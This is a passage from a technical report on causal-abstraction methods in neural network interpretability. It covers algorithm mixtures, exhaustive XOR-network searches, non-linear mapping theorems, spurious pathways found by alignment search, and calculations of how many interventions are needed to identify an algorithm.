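The separation condition concerns permitted sources, and a dataset may not include the ones a researcher needs. Suppose a dataset contains only the 45 inputs, out of 1,000, in which Z equals X + Y. Between any two of them, Z changes by as much as X + Y, so M^XY and M^Z always make the same prediction. If the network uses M^XY on all 45, then all 2⁴⁵ (about 35 trillion) ways of assigning M^XY or M^Z to each input fit the results perfectly.

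Scoring pairs only within cells restricts the sources in the same way, as the Boolean task showed.

Khanzadeh and colleagues built a similar restriction into images of three coloured handwritten digits, in which the colour of the ink varied with the size of the digit. They trained networks on 60,000 examples, and the networks made no errors on similar held-out images. But when the researchers edited one digit at a time, the networks' answers were wrong, judged by the digits' shapes, for 26 percent of the edits. On the original images, a network that uses shape and one that uses colour give the same answers. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that this sort of ambiguity remains no matter how many such images a learner is trained on.

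### One algorithm with an "if"

Different descriptions of a model can predict the same result for every intervention. In the example where the size of X determines the method, the combined model contains three algorithms. A programmer could write it as a single algorithm that first checks whether X is at most 3, then whether it is at most 6, and adds accordingly. Both versions have the same variables and rules, so every intervention on them has the same result.

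All mixtures of the seven candidates can take this form. Let a, b and c be switches, each equal to 0 or 1 and not all 0, and let

$$P = aX + bY + cZ, \qquad O = P + (1-a)X + (1-b)Y + (1-c)Z$$

Setting a and b to 1 and c to 0 gives M^XY, and the other settings give the other six candidates. A mixture is therefore one algorithm that sets the three switches according to the input and adds the numbers in the corresponding order. Conversely, a researcher could split M^XY into one algorithm for X up to 5 and another for X above 5, although both do the same thing.

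Interventions on P therefore can't determine how many algorithms a network has. They can show that the network handles two inputs differently, but someone must still decide whether to call this two algorithms or two branches of one. That decision depends partly on how short the description is. "If X is at most 3" is a short rule that covers 300 inputs, whereas a mixture without such a rule needs a list of 1,000 assignments. Treating them as branches also suggests looking for a place in the network that stores the switches and patching it.

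### Every explanation of a very small network

The addition example assumes we know where P is located. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption and searches for every explanation that meets the field's usual standards, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. Its main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. The network computes XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true.

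The researchers searched in two ways. The first starts with circuits, which are subsets of the network's neurons and connections. They removed everything outside a circuit and kept the circuit if it still computed XOR without error. They then looked for interpretations of the circuits they kept. An interpretation assigns each neuron a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", that matches the neuron's activity on the data.

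The second search starts with an algorithm, written as a logical formula for XOR. It tries every group of neurons as a location for each intermediate value and keeps the mappings with an IIA of 1. To avoid counting near-duplicates, it leaves out any mapping contained in a larger perfect mapping.

In this one network, the first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. In the second search, Méloux and colleagues tried only two formulas. Both fit perfectly, with 159 perfect mappings in total, so neither the algorithm nor its location was unique.

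A fuller list for another network of the same size contains 59 perfect circuits with 114,230 interpretations, and 4 of the 56 possible XOR formulas fit. Some of the differences between these explanations matter more than others.

Some interpretations make different predictions that the search didn't test. Méloux and colleagues list 24 interpretations of one circuit, and the first two differ only in the output neuron, which takes input from two neurons, U and V. In one interpretation the output is "not U", and in the other it is "V and not U". These disagree only when U and V are both 0, which never happens on the four possible inputs. But a researcher could make it happen by running the network on (0, 1) and replacing V with its value from (1, 1). The first interpretation then predicts "true" and the second "false". Because this intervention can distinguish them, the count of 114,230 overstates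 how many explanations would remain after testing with interventions.

Other explanations are the same apart from their labels. Two of the four formulas that fit are "(A or B) and not (A and B)" and "not ((A and B) or not (A or B))". Both use the same pairs of neurons, but what counts as "true" for each neuron in the first formula counts as "false" in the second. No intervention could distinguish them, but a researcher loses nothing by treating them as one algorithm.

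The ambiguity about location is more substantial. Two neurons in the first hidden layer each pass every test for "A or B", so the researcher can't tell which one is the variable. In one set of networks trained on single gates, Méloux and colleagues found an average of 2.7 algorithms and 9.86 mappings per network. The ambiguity in the second search is therefore more about where an algorithm is than which algorithm it is.

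Larger networks had more explanations. As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number rose as follows, leaving out networks in which they found no explanation at all:

| Search | Two neurons per layer | Five neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits and their interpretations | 38 | 910,000 |
| Algorithms and their mappings | 8 | 3,700 |

Fewer than 2 percent of the trained networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The figures for circuits are lower bounds, because the researchers skipped circuits that contained most of the network.

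Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to four gates. Training to a lower error slightly reduced the number of algorithms, but not the number of mappings for each algorithm. Méloux and colleagues also found multiple explanations in untrained networks that computed a gate by chance, so training isn't the only source of the ambiguity.

They then tried a more realistic task, telling handwritten zeros from ones. The full network was too large for an exhaustive search, so they examined only its last few layers, which had three neurons each. These layers alone contained 3,209 perfect circuits. Any perfect circuit in the earlier layers could continue into each of these circuits, so the full network has either no perfect circuit or at least 3,209.

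Méloux and colleagues looked for a single algorithm that covers all inputs, and allowing mixtures can only add to the explanations that fit. If two formulas both have an IIA of 1 on the four XOR inputs, a researcher can divide the inputs between them in any way and still get perfect accuracy on each formula's share. There are 16 ways to do this, and 14 of them use both formulas. A perfect score is therefore weak evidence for a mixture when one of its parts already explains every input by itself.

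### Mixtures in statistics

Statisticians have proved theorems about a related problem, in which the data come from several causal models and nobody recorded which model produced which observation. *Disentangling Mixtures of Unknown Causal Interventions* (Kumar and Sinha, 2021) uses gene editing as its motivating example. An editing tool can cut DNA at unintended sites, which can differ from one animal to the next. The measurements then mix several unknown interventions, and the researcher wants to recover each intervention and its share of the animals.

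Their simplest example shows that this is impossible in general. Suppose a variable V is normally 0 half the time and 1 half the time, but 60 percent of the measurements are 0. Some animals may have had V forced to 0 and others may have had it forced to 1. The following explanations all fit:

| Forced to 0 | Forced to 1 | Unaffected | Share of measurements with V = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 80% | 20% + 40% = 60% |
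| 40% | 20% | 40% | 40% + 20% = 60% |
| 60% | 40% | 0% | 60% |

Kumar and Sinha prove that two assumptions make the answer unique when the researcher knows the normal causal model. The first, exclusion, is that every variable has at least one value that none of the interventions forces it to take. The researcher doesn't need to know in advance which value that is. In the example, exclusion means that either nobody had V forced to 1 or nobody had it forced to 0. Only the first row of the table meets this condition.

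The second assumption, positivity, is that every combination of values has some chance of occurring without an intervention. If V were always 0, forcing it to 0 would change nothing, and we couldn't tell from any data how often it had been forced. A patch that changes nothing in a network causes the same problem.

Stronger assumptions about the form of the model can replace knowledge of the causal structure. Kumar, Shiragur and Uhler (2024), in *Learning Mixtures of Unknown Causal Interventions*, study models in which each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus normally distributed noise. Each unknown intervention alters one variable. They prove that enough data determine all the components of the mixture, provided that each intervention changes the average or spread of the variable's noise, or the weights on its causes. Weaker changes require more data. With separate data from the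 unaltered system and a further technical assumption, a researcher can also narrow the causal graph down to a group of graphs that these interventions can't distinguish.

The problem is harder when the components have different causal graphs. *Interventional Causal Discovery in a Mixture of DAGs* (Varici, Katz and colleagues, 2024) considers data from several directed acyclic graphs (DAGs), which are sets of arrows from causes to effects with no loops. The researcher can intervene on any set of variables, but the intervention applies to every component, and the data still don't show which component produced each observation.

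Even with all possible interventions, the components of a mixture may remain unidentifiable. Varici and colleagues give an example with two mixtures. In the first mixture, variable 1 affects both variables 2 and 3 in one component and neither in the other. In the second, variable 1 affects only variable 2 in one component and only variable 3 in the other. These mixtures can produce the same distributions under every set of interventions. When they do, the data show that both effects exist but not whether they occur in the same component.

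Interventions can recover the set of all arrows that appear in at least one component, but this takes larger interventions than a single graph would. In a mixture, two variables can be correlated even though no component connects them, for instance because both tend to be higher in one component than in the other. So to check whether one variable directly affects another, a researcher may have to intervene on several variables at once. The number needed is at most one more than the number of direct causes the second variable has across all components, and Varici and colleagues prove that some mixtures require that many.

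Sometimes the arrows in a mixture reveal its components. If a mixture of two graphs contains arrows from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 1, the arrows can't all belong to one graph, because they would form a loop. Varici and colleagues show that this constraint, combined with the information their method provides about indirect effects, leaves only one way to divide the arrows between the two graphs.

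### Running the same input again

These limits arise largely because a statistician usually sees each unit, such as an animal or a patient, under only one condition. But a researcher can run a neural network on the same input any number of times, changing only the intervention.

This would distinguish the two mixtures in the example with three variables. If we change variable 1 in one unit, variables 2 and 3 either both respond or both stay the same in the first mixture, but exactly one of them responds in the second. Two runs of the same unit, with and without the change, reveal this difference, which may not be visible in a population where each unit is run only once.

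*On the Identifiability of Causal Abstractions* (Li, Kaba and Ravanbakhsh, 2025) studies pairs of observations of the same system, taken before and after a random, unknown intervention. It builds on a result by Brehmer and colleagues that such pairs can reveal the full causal model if interventions sometimes target each variable on its own. When the possible interventions target only certain groups of variables, the pairs may identify only a coarser version of the model. A researcher studying a neural network can choose the intervention and repeat it, but still needs the right interventions to be available.

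Repeated runs lose their advantage if a researcher keeps only the average. An overall IIA combines results from many inputs, much as the 60 percent in the gene-editing example combines many animals. The separation condition applies only if the researcher keeps the results for each base and source separate.

In another respect, the statisticians have the easier problem. Kumar and Sinha, like Varici and colleagues, start with variables that someone has already defined and measured, such as the activity of a gene. Researchers studying a network have to find the variables among thousands of internal numbers, and where they look affects which interventions are possible.

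## Can a flexible enough mapping make any algorithm fit?

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds a variable's location by fitting a rotation to the candidate algorithm's predictions. A high score may mean that the network contains the variable, or that the mapping is flexible enough to produce the right answers without it.

A rotation is only one kind of mapping. The definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible function that turns the hidden state into new coordinates. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without a limit on this function, the test can't rule out any algorithm that solves the task.

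### The non-linear mapping theorem

Under five assumptions, there is always a mapping that makes network and algorithm agree on every interchange:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, even if the list never ends. This is true of text and digital images.
- Different inputs produce different hidden states at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- At every layer, each possible answer has at least one hidden state that makes the network choose it without a tie.
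- The network is large enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Most of these assumptions are easy to meet. Sutter and colleagues prove that untrained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, almost always satisfy the second assumption if they compute with unlimited precision. The third can fail in a language model with a large vocabulary, although the evidence they cite suggests this is rare.

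The proof constructs a mapping that works like a lookup table. It gives new coordinates to every hidden state that occurs in an ordinary run, chosen so that any single coordinate identifies the input. After the researcher swaps the coordinate that stands for P, that coordinate identifies the source and the others identify the base. Together they determine what each candidate predicts. In the addition network, with (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 9, 5) as the source, M^XY predicts 16 and M^YZ predicts 15.

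One mapping makes M^XY fit by converting this combination of coordinates into a hidden state that makes the network output 16. A different mapping makes M^YZ fit by converting the same combination into a hidden state that makes the network output 15. Infinitely many hidden states produce each answer, because a small enough change to one of them doesn't change the answer. Every combination can therefore have its own hidden state, which keeps the mapping reversible. The mapping does the addition, and the network only turns the resulting state into an answer.

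The theorem also covers mixtures, since any mixture of the seven addition candidates can be written as one algorithm with switches. Under the same assumptions, all 7¹⁰⁰⁰ mixtures fit the same network perfectly, each through its own mapping. Choosing a source input well can't separate them, because that works only when the mapping is fixed.

### Linear and non-linear mappings in practice

The theorem guarantees that such a mapping exists, but training might not find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained mappings of different flexibility and compared their IIA. The simplest swapped individual neurons, the next used rotations as DAS does, and the most flexible was a reversible neural network.

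One experiment used a small network that receives four vectors and answers "true" if the first pair and the last pair are either both equal or both unequal. A candidate algorithm stores the results of these two comparisons as separate variables. With rotations, its IIA fell substantially at the third layer, which a researcher might take as a sign that the network no longer stores the results separately there. With the non-linear mapping, IIA was nearly perfect at all three layers. The most flexible mapping also reached an IIA of over 80 percent on a network with random weights, on a task with only two possible answers.

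Another candidate, which stores a copy of the first vector, scored about 50 percent under every mapping. The mapping may have been too small, which would explain the apparent conflict with the theorem. It couldn't get above 55 percent even on its training set of 1,280,000 interventions. When the researchers cut the set to 1,000, the mapping fitted over 99 percent of them. A low score can therefore result from a limited mapping as well as from a wrong algorithm.

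The second experiment used language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. In a typical prompt, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". The candidate algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second.

The non-linear mapping reached an IIA of 100 percent on untrained models of every size. The largest model began to master the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer mapping was nearly perfect throughout training and even before it began. The score for rotations rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy and was nearly perfect only when the model was fully trained.

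These untrained models don't meet the theorem's last assumption, since they can't solve the task without a patch. But IIA measures accuracy on patched runs, where the mapping can change the hidden state to one that produces the right answer.

The results for rotations look more trustworthy because they vary with how well the model can do the task. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may have learned part of the task.

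### Spurious pathways

Linear mappings can also create a connection that the network lacks. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe two unrelated directions in the hidden state. Two kinds of input differ along the separating direction, and moving the hidden state along the steering direction changes the output. An alignment can join the two directions, so that a patch turns a difference along the first into a movement along the second. The patch then controls the output through a spurious pathway, which the researchers call a parasite feature.

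Their example is a rule that no English speaker follows, in which the gender of a singular subject decides whether the verb is "is" or "are". Suppose one coordinate of the hidden state is −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman". Another coordinate controls the verb, giving "are" above 0 and "is" below 0, and it is −0.5 for both subjects. A DAS patch along the diagonal between these coordinates, with "the man" as the base and "the woman" as the source, gives

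$$\begin{pmatrix}-1\\-0.5\end{pmatrix}+\frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0\\0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

The verb coordinate is now above 0, so the network continues with "are". The intervention succeeds even though the network never uses gender to choose the verb.

Rotations limit how far this can go. When the two directions are perpendicular, a rotation can turn a difference of 2 along one of them into a movement of at most 1 along the other. If "are" required a value above 5, the patch would fail. A general linear mapping has no such limit, because it can measure the difference along one direction r and move the state along another direction w:

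$$h' = h_b + \big(r\cdot(h_s-h_b)\big)\,w, \qquad r\cdot w = 1$$

With r = (1, 0) and w = (1, 3), the same patch raises the verb coordinate by 6.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that an invertible linear mapping can create such a pathway whenever

$$\frac{g}{v} > \frac{m+t}{2d}$$

Along the steering direction, t is the distance from zero at which the output is certain to change, g is the smallest distance between any hidden state and that threshold, and m is the largest distance between any hidden state and zero. Along the separating direction, d is the smallest distance between an input of either kind and the midpoint, and v is the largest difference between two inputs of the same kind. The condition holds when the two kinds of input form tight clusters far apart. A similar theorem covers rotations, under stricter conditions.

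The researchers then looked for spurious pathways in real models. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99 percent accuracy, and one plausible algorithm has a variable for the carried 1. If the base is 27 + 64, which carries, and the source is 18 + 11, which doesn't, swapping this variable should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier work had failed to find the variable with rotations. Sutter, Yao and colleagues added a linear map on only two of the rotated coordinates and swapped one of the two, which worked well at layer 20.

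They next trained the same kind of mapping to make the carry change the answer by a different number from 1 to 9. No sensible way of adding has a carry worth 7, yet every version was at least 96.6 percent accurate. Deleting the two coordinates found for the original carry lowered the model's addition accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. Models can sometimes compensate for deleted parts, so this result isn't conclusive by itself. The model may also represent the carry in some non-linear way that this mapping missed.

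Patches could also impose the rule linking gender to verbs on real models. In Qwen2-1.5B, patches using the more flexible mapping at the best layer made the intended verb form about 17 times likelier relative to the other form, compared with about 8 times for rotations. In GPT-2 Medium, a larger version of the network in the addition experiments, the two methods did about equally well, at about 13 times for rotations and 12 times for the more flexible mapping. Rotations may therefore have found a spurious pathway in that model, though the researchers do not settle the question.

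Mapping how the output varies with the two coordinates can help expose a spurious pathway. Sutter, Yao and colleagues moved hidden states to points across this plane and recorded how the output changed. In the spurious cases, both kinds of input lay in a region where the output stayed the same, and the output changed only in a perpendicular direction. For a genuine feature, whether the subject is singular or plural, each kind of input already lay in the region that produces the matching verb form.

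### The dispute over subspace patching

Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda had raised a similar concern in 2023, arguing that patching a subspace can create an "interpretability illusion" by activating a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. In a simple example, a network has three hidden units, which hold x, 0 and x on input x. Its output is twice the second unit plus the third. Because the second unit is always 0 on ordinary runs, the output then depends only on the third.

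Suppose we patch along the diagonal between the first two units, with x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source. The units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if we had replaced x. But the patch changed only the first unit, which has no effect on the output, and the second, which is normally inactive. The third unit, which carries x to the output, stayed the same.

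Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, several of whom had helped develop DAS, replied in 2024. They argued that a network's genuine representation of a variable can lie partly in directions that later layers ignore, so a patch that uses those directions isn't necessarily misleading. They also argued that whether such a patch is misleading depends on how one defines causation, a point that other researchers repeated in 2025.

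Both sides accept that patches like this exist, but disagree over whether they misrepresent the network. Later work has made the ignored directions less central. Sutter, Yao and colleagues treat the 2023 illusions as a special case of spurious pathways, which can also arise when the network uses both directions in ordinary runs. In their view, such a pathway is misleading because it joins causally unrelated directions. They define "causally unrelated" only informally, so the dispute is now over what counts as causally unrelated. Gender and verb number are clearly unrelated, but a carry and a change of 10 in the answer are related in any textbook method of addition. The case against the carry variable therefore depends on the experiments with other numbers and on the deletion test.

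### Each candidate brings its own alignment

A mixture of algorithms has more freedom to fit the data than any one of them alone. For the addition task, Pîslar and colleagues fitted a separate alignment for each candidate algorithm. Each alignment selects a 64-dimensional subspace of a hidden state with 4,608 numbers, which requires setting 64 × (4,608 − 64) = 290,816 independent values, somewhat more than the 256,000 pairs used to train it. Six candidates together have about 1.7 million such values. These counts don't prove overfitting, but they show how much a mixture can adapt to the data.

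Dividing the inputs into cells also hides evidence against a bad alignment. Suppose a candidate algorithm is aligned to a spurious pathway that works only when the base and source both come from the same group of 300 inputs out of 1,000. Tested on all the inputs, the candidate would have an IIA of about 0.3² = 0.09, and a researcher would reject it. But a search for a mixture can assign it exactly those 300 inputs, where its IIA is 1.

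The condition for spurious pathways shows why this is a general risk. Removing inputs from a group never decreases d or the smallest distance g, and it never increases v or m. Any change in these quantities therefore makes the inequality easier to satisfy. As a result, a pathway that fails on the whole dataset may work within a cell, and a search for accurate cells will tend to find it.

The addition experiment gives some evidence that rotations of this size can't make every candidate fit at every layer. At layer 11, only the trivial model fitted, although the other candidates had as many adjustable values as at earlier layers. This is weaker evidence about the middle layers, where the hidden state still separates inputs by X, Y and Z and so gives a rotation more directions to use.

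### Restrictions on the alignment

The most common restriction allows only rotations, which assumes that the network stores each variable in its own linear subspace. The variable's values needn't lie on a straight line within that subspace. For example, some researchers have found that language models represent numbers along a helix, and a patch can swap the whole subspace that contains the helix.

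Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, specify exactly which reversible changes of coordinates preserve causal meaning. They divide the coordinates into blocks, one for each variable of the algorithm, and consider interventions that replace whole blocks. Any reversible change within a block, however non-linear, preserves the causal meaning of every algorithm described in terms of those blocks. So does moving coordinates to new positions, as long as the researcher keeps track of which ones belong to the same block. Every other reversible change fails to preserve the causal meaning of at least one such algorithm.

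Their example has two bits in separate blocks. Suppose we replace the first bit with a new bit that is 1 when the original bits differ, and keep the second. Setting the original first bit to 0 now means copying the second bit into the new bit. The intervention no longer sets a block to a fixed value, because the value depends on the other block.

For DAS, this means that flexibility within the swapped subspace is harmless, and a mapping gains power only by mixing swapped coordinates with those that stay in place. In the carry experiment, the linear map mixed two coordinates and the patch swapped only one of them. If the patch had swapped both, the linear map would have cancelled out, leaving an ordinary two-dimensional DAS patch. The theorem takes the original blocks as given, so it can't be used to check whether they were the right ones. Zaghw and colleagues also point out that a particular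 description can survive some mixing by chance.

Restricting the size of the subspace assumes that a few numbers are enough to store the variable. In the experiments with non-linear mappings, swapping more coordinates raised IIA, so a small subspace removes some freedom. But the non-linear theorem requires only one coordinate per variable, and the carry patch also swapped only one. Restricting the subspace is therefore useful only if the mapping is also restricted.

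For mixtures, a researcher can also require all cells to share one alignment. This assumes that the network stores its intermediate result in the same place and form whichever algorithm it uses. The six addition candidates would then have 290,816 adjustable values between them instead of 1.7 million, and interchanges between cells would become meaningful tests. However, a real mixture could fail under this requirement if the network stores one variable in different places for different inputs, as Geiger and colleagues suspected of BERT.

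No single restriction on the mapping is right for every network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues recommend linear mappings when researchers have independent reason to expect that the network stores information linearly. Otherwise, they see no principled way to decide how much added complexity in the mapping a gain in accuracy justifies.

### Controls

Testing on held-out inputs can reveal that a mapping has memorised its training data. In the main Pythia experiment, training and test sentences differed but could contain the same names. When the researchers used separate sets of names for training and testing, even complex mappings failed on the untrained model. On the trained model, the non-linear mapping remained perfect and rotations still worked reasonably well.

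It therefore matters what is held out of training. Most of the interchanges that Pîslar and colleagues scored in the addition task were absent from training, but they paired inputs that had appeared there, which is like testing on new sentences with familiar names. A stricter test of M^XY would exclude certain values of X + Y from training.

Spurious pathways can pass even this kind of test. Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained a mapping on Llama-3.1-8B that used the topic of a review, food or entertainment, to control whether the model called it positive or negative. With nouns and adjectives that didn't appear in training, the patch still raised the odds of the intended label over the other about 37-fold. The directions for topic and sentiment are general features of the model, so a pathway that joins them also works on new words.

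Fitting the mapping to an untrained network gives a baseline for how well the mapping can score by itself, since the network hasn't learned the algorithm. But an untrained network may also lack the organised directions that a spurious pathway needs, so a low score there doesn't rule out a spurious fit in the trained network. A researcher can check for one by fitting an absurd candidate to the trained network, such as a carry worth 7. If the absurd candidate scores as well as the serious one, the serious one's score is weak evidence that the network runs that algorithm.

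Researchers can also test their methods on a network whose algorithm they know. Interchange intervention training (Geiger and colleagues, 2022) fixes the alignment and adjusts the network's weights until patched runs match the algorithm, which reverses the roles in DAS. Sutter, Minder and colleagues used it with two algorithms for the same logical task, where A, B and C each stand for whether two vectors are equal. One computes "A and B" and "B and C" and joins them with "or". The other computes "A or C" and joins it to B with "and". The table gives the IIA at the layer where training had placed the variables.

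| Algorithm built into the network | Rotation, built-in algorithm | Rotation, other algorithm | Non-linear mapping, either algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A and B" or "B and C" | about 1 | about 0.75 | about 1 |
| B and "A or C" | about 1 | about 0.65 | about 1 |

Rotations identified the right algorithm both times, while the non-linear mapping did not distinguish between the two algorithms. But the comparison favours rotations, because training had put each variable in its own set of 12 neurons. The comparison shows that rotations work when the network stores its variables linearly, but it doesn't show how often ordinary networks do so.

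The same training could produce a network with a known mixture, for example one that uses M^XY when X is at most 5 and M^YZ otherwise. Researchers could then check whether the search for cells recovers that boundary. They could also run the search on a network trained to use M^XY for every input, to measure how often the search produces a false mixture.

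## How many interventions are needed?

A researcher who has fixed the alignment and listed the candidate algorithms can use a counting argument to find the minimum number of interventions that could single out one mixture. The counts below for one input, many inputs and noisy results are this report's own calculations.

### The minimum for one input

Suppose K candidates could explain how the network handles one base input, and each intervention has r distinguishable outcomes. T interventions can produce at most $r^T$ different sequences of outcomes. If two candidates predict the same sequence, the results can't distinguish them, so there must be at least as many sequences as candidates:

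$$r^T \ge K, \qquad \text{so} \qquad T \ge \lceil \log_r K \rceil$$

The half-brackets mean rounding up. The addition task has 7 candidates and 28 possible answers, so the minimum is one intervention, which is enough if the source is well chosen. If the researcher could see only whether the sum was odd or even, the minimum would be three.

The Boolean task has 13 candidates, including the trivial model M^O, and only two answers, so distinguishing the candidates takes at least four interventions. For the base "True and True", the four sources in this table are enough. Q is the value inside the outer brackets.

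| Source | Candidates that predict a change to "false" |
|---|---|
| (not True) and True | M^OP₂, M^X′, M^Q, M^V, M^O |
| True and (not True) | M^OP₃, M^Y′, M^Q, M^W, M^O |
| not ((not False) and True) | M^X, M^OP₁, M^OP₂, M^V, M^W, M^O |
| not (True and (not False)) | M^Y, M^OP₁, M^OP₃, M^V, M^W, M^O |

If the answer changes only for the sources in the first and third rows, the algorithm is M^OP₂. Every other candidate also has its own pattern, except M^B and M^B′, which store the joining word before and after De Morgan's laws are applied, respectively. Neither ever predicts a change, because "True and True" and "True or True" are both true. No source can therefore separate these two on this base.

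The minimum is not always achievable. If each available source distinguishes one candidate from the others but not the others from each other, narrowing seven candidates to one can take six interventions.

Fewer interventions are needed when each result gives more information than a yes or no. *The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) studies systems with m possible causes and m possible effects, where each cause may or may not influence each effect. There are $2^{m^2}$ such systems, and they all look the same without interventions, because all the variables always equal one another. Setting one cause to 0 forces every effect it influences to 0, while the other effects are still 1 half the time. The exact distribution of results therefore reveals all m of that cause's connections at once. Emadi proves that m interventions are enough to identify the system, and that the worst case requires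 that many. With ten causes, ten interventions can identify one of $2^{100}$ systems, whereas yes-or-no results would require at least 100 interventions.

A language model's full list of scores also contains more information than its top answer. Recording the scores helps only if the candidates predict different scores.

### From one input to all inputs

If nothing connects the algorithm used on one input to the algorithm used on another, the researcher has to test every input. In a shared-site test with 1,000 addition inputs, the researcher needs 1,000 interventions, one with each input as the base. If the researcher skips one base, seven mixtures fit the results equally well.

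Far fewer interventions are needed if the researcher knows that the network follows a simple rule, using one candidate when X is at or below some boundary and possibly another when X is above it. One intervention on a base with X = 1 and one on a base with X = 10 identify the two candidates. If they differ, the boundary has nine possible positions, and the researcher can find it with at most four more interventions by repeatedly testing the middle of the remaining range. Six interventions are therefore enough to determine which candidate the network uses on each of the 1,000 inputs.

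Usually the researcher doesn't know that such a rule exists. A standard bound from learning theory gives the number of random base inputs needed to test a list of H possible rules. The researcher discards every rule that gets any of the sampled inputs wrong. With probability at least 1 − δ, every remaining rule is wrong on at most a share ε of all inputs if the sample size n satisfies

$$n \ge \frac{\ln H + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

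The table uses ε = δ = 0.05 and assumes that each intervention identifies the algorithm used on its base.

| Rules allowed | Number of rules | Random inputs needed |
|---|---|---|
| One boundary on X | 385 | 179 |
| One boundary on X, Y or Z | 1,141 | 201 |
| Any assignment of candidates to inputs | 7¹⁰⁰⁰ | about 39,000 |

Tripling the number of simple rules raises the number of inputs needed by only 22. If any assignment is allowed, the number needed is far more than the 1,000 inputs that exist, so sampling has no advantage over testing them all.

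### Allowing for noise

These counts assume that the right candidate always predicts the output, but real alignments are imperfect. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes a network in which the input and the intervention determine the output, so results vary only because the researcher samples inputs and interventions. Repeating the same interchange gives no new information, so the researcher has to use different sources to average out the failures.

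Suppose two candidates each have their own location in the network, and the researcher tests each with 13 random sources on the same base. The right candidate succeeds 90 percent of the time and the wrong one 50 percent, which is chance level for a yes-or-no answer. The researcher chooses the candidate with more successes and tosses a coin if they tie. With C successes for the right candidate and W for the wrong one, the chance of choosing wrongly is

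$$P(\text{error}) = P(W > C) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(W = C)$$

If the tests are independent, C and W follow binomial distributions. The error is the sum of the last column:

| Successes of the right candidate | Probability | Chance that the wrong one is chosen | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 25.4% | 0.006% | 0.002% |
| 12 | 36.7% | 0.09% | 0.034% |
| 11 | 24.5% | 0.65% | 0.158% |
| 10 | 10.0% | 2.9% | 0.286% |
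| 9 | 2.8% | 9.0% | 0.249% |
| 8 or fewer | 0.6% | 24% | 0.156% |

The total is about 0.9 percent. With 5 sources per candidate the error would be 7.6 percent, and with 9 it would be 2.5 percent.

The number of sources needed depends heavily on how often the wrong candidate succeeds. If it succeeds only 10 percent of the time, as it might when there are many possible answers, three sources per candidate are enough for an error below 1 percent. If it succeeds 80 percent of the time, the researcher needs about 135. Most of the effort therefore goes into distinguishing between candidates that both fit fairly well.

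An error of 0.9 percent per input still means about nine wrong assignments among 1,000 inputs. When the success rates are 90 and 50 percent, the error per input with n sources per candidate is at most $0.8^n$. With 45 sources, the expected number of wrong assignments falls to at most about 0.04, so the researcher can be at least 95 percent sure that every assignment is right.

Mixtures raise the number further if a candidate works only when both the base and the source lie in its cell. If the cell contains a fifth of the inputs, the researcher needs about 65 random sources to get 13 from it. More sources can't correct a systematic failure, so if the alignment is wrong for a particular base, the right candidate may lose however many the researcher tries.

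### How many interventions researchers run

Published experiments use far more interventions than these minimums. Pîslar and colleagues tested every ordered pair of inputs, which takes 999,000 interventions per candidate for the 1,000 addition inputs and 4,032 for the 64 Boolean inputs. Using thirteen sources per base would reduce these to 13,000 and 832. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues also tested all pairs of 1,000 examples for each combination of a variable and a location in the network.

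Testing all pairs lets a researcher score any proposed cell without running the network again, which is useful because the cells aren't known in advance. It also includes the pairs that cross between cells. But if a researcher needs only the overall interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), 1,000 random pairs are enough to estimate it to within about 3 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence.

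Finding the alignment can take more patched runs than testing it. For the addition task, Pîslar and colleagues went through the 256,000 training pairs four times for each of their 216 alignments. That makes about 221 million patched runs, compared with 6 million to test all six nontrivial candidates at one layer.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran 1.2 million interventions for one setting of their study of list look-up. The list had 20 groups of items, and each of the three mechanisms could point to any group, giving 20³ = 8,000 combinations. The researchers ran 150 interventions for each combination and averaged the model's output probabilities. They needed this many because they were measuring how strongly each mechanism affects every possible answer, which takes more data than choosing one candidate from a list. Even with 150 interventions, each average probability has a standard error of up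 to 4 percentage points.

### Choosing each intervention after seeing the last result

Many interventions in a complete set are uninformative because every candidate predicts the same result. Interventional Separation Selection (ISS), an elimination procedure from Khanzadeh and colleagues, skips these. It starts with every candidate that fits the unpatched data and calculates each one's predictions without running the network. It then runs the intervention that uses the fewest resources among those for which at least two candidates' predictions differ, and discards the candidates that predicted wrongly. It repeats this until the remaining candidates' predictions match for every intervention within a resource limit. If no candidates remain, none of the original candidates was correct.

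The cost measures how far an intervention moves the system from the observed situation. In the addition task, we could charge 1 for each number that differs between base and source. With (2, 3, 4) as the base and a cost limit of 1, ISS might proceed like this:

| Source | Network's output | Candidates that remain |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 3, 4) | 12 | M^X, M^XY, M^XZ, M^XYZ |
| (2, 6, 4) | 12 | M^XY, M^XYZ |
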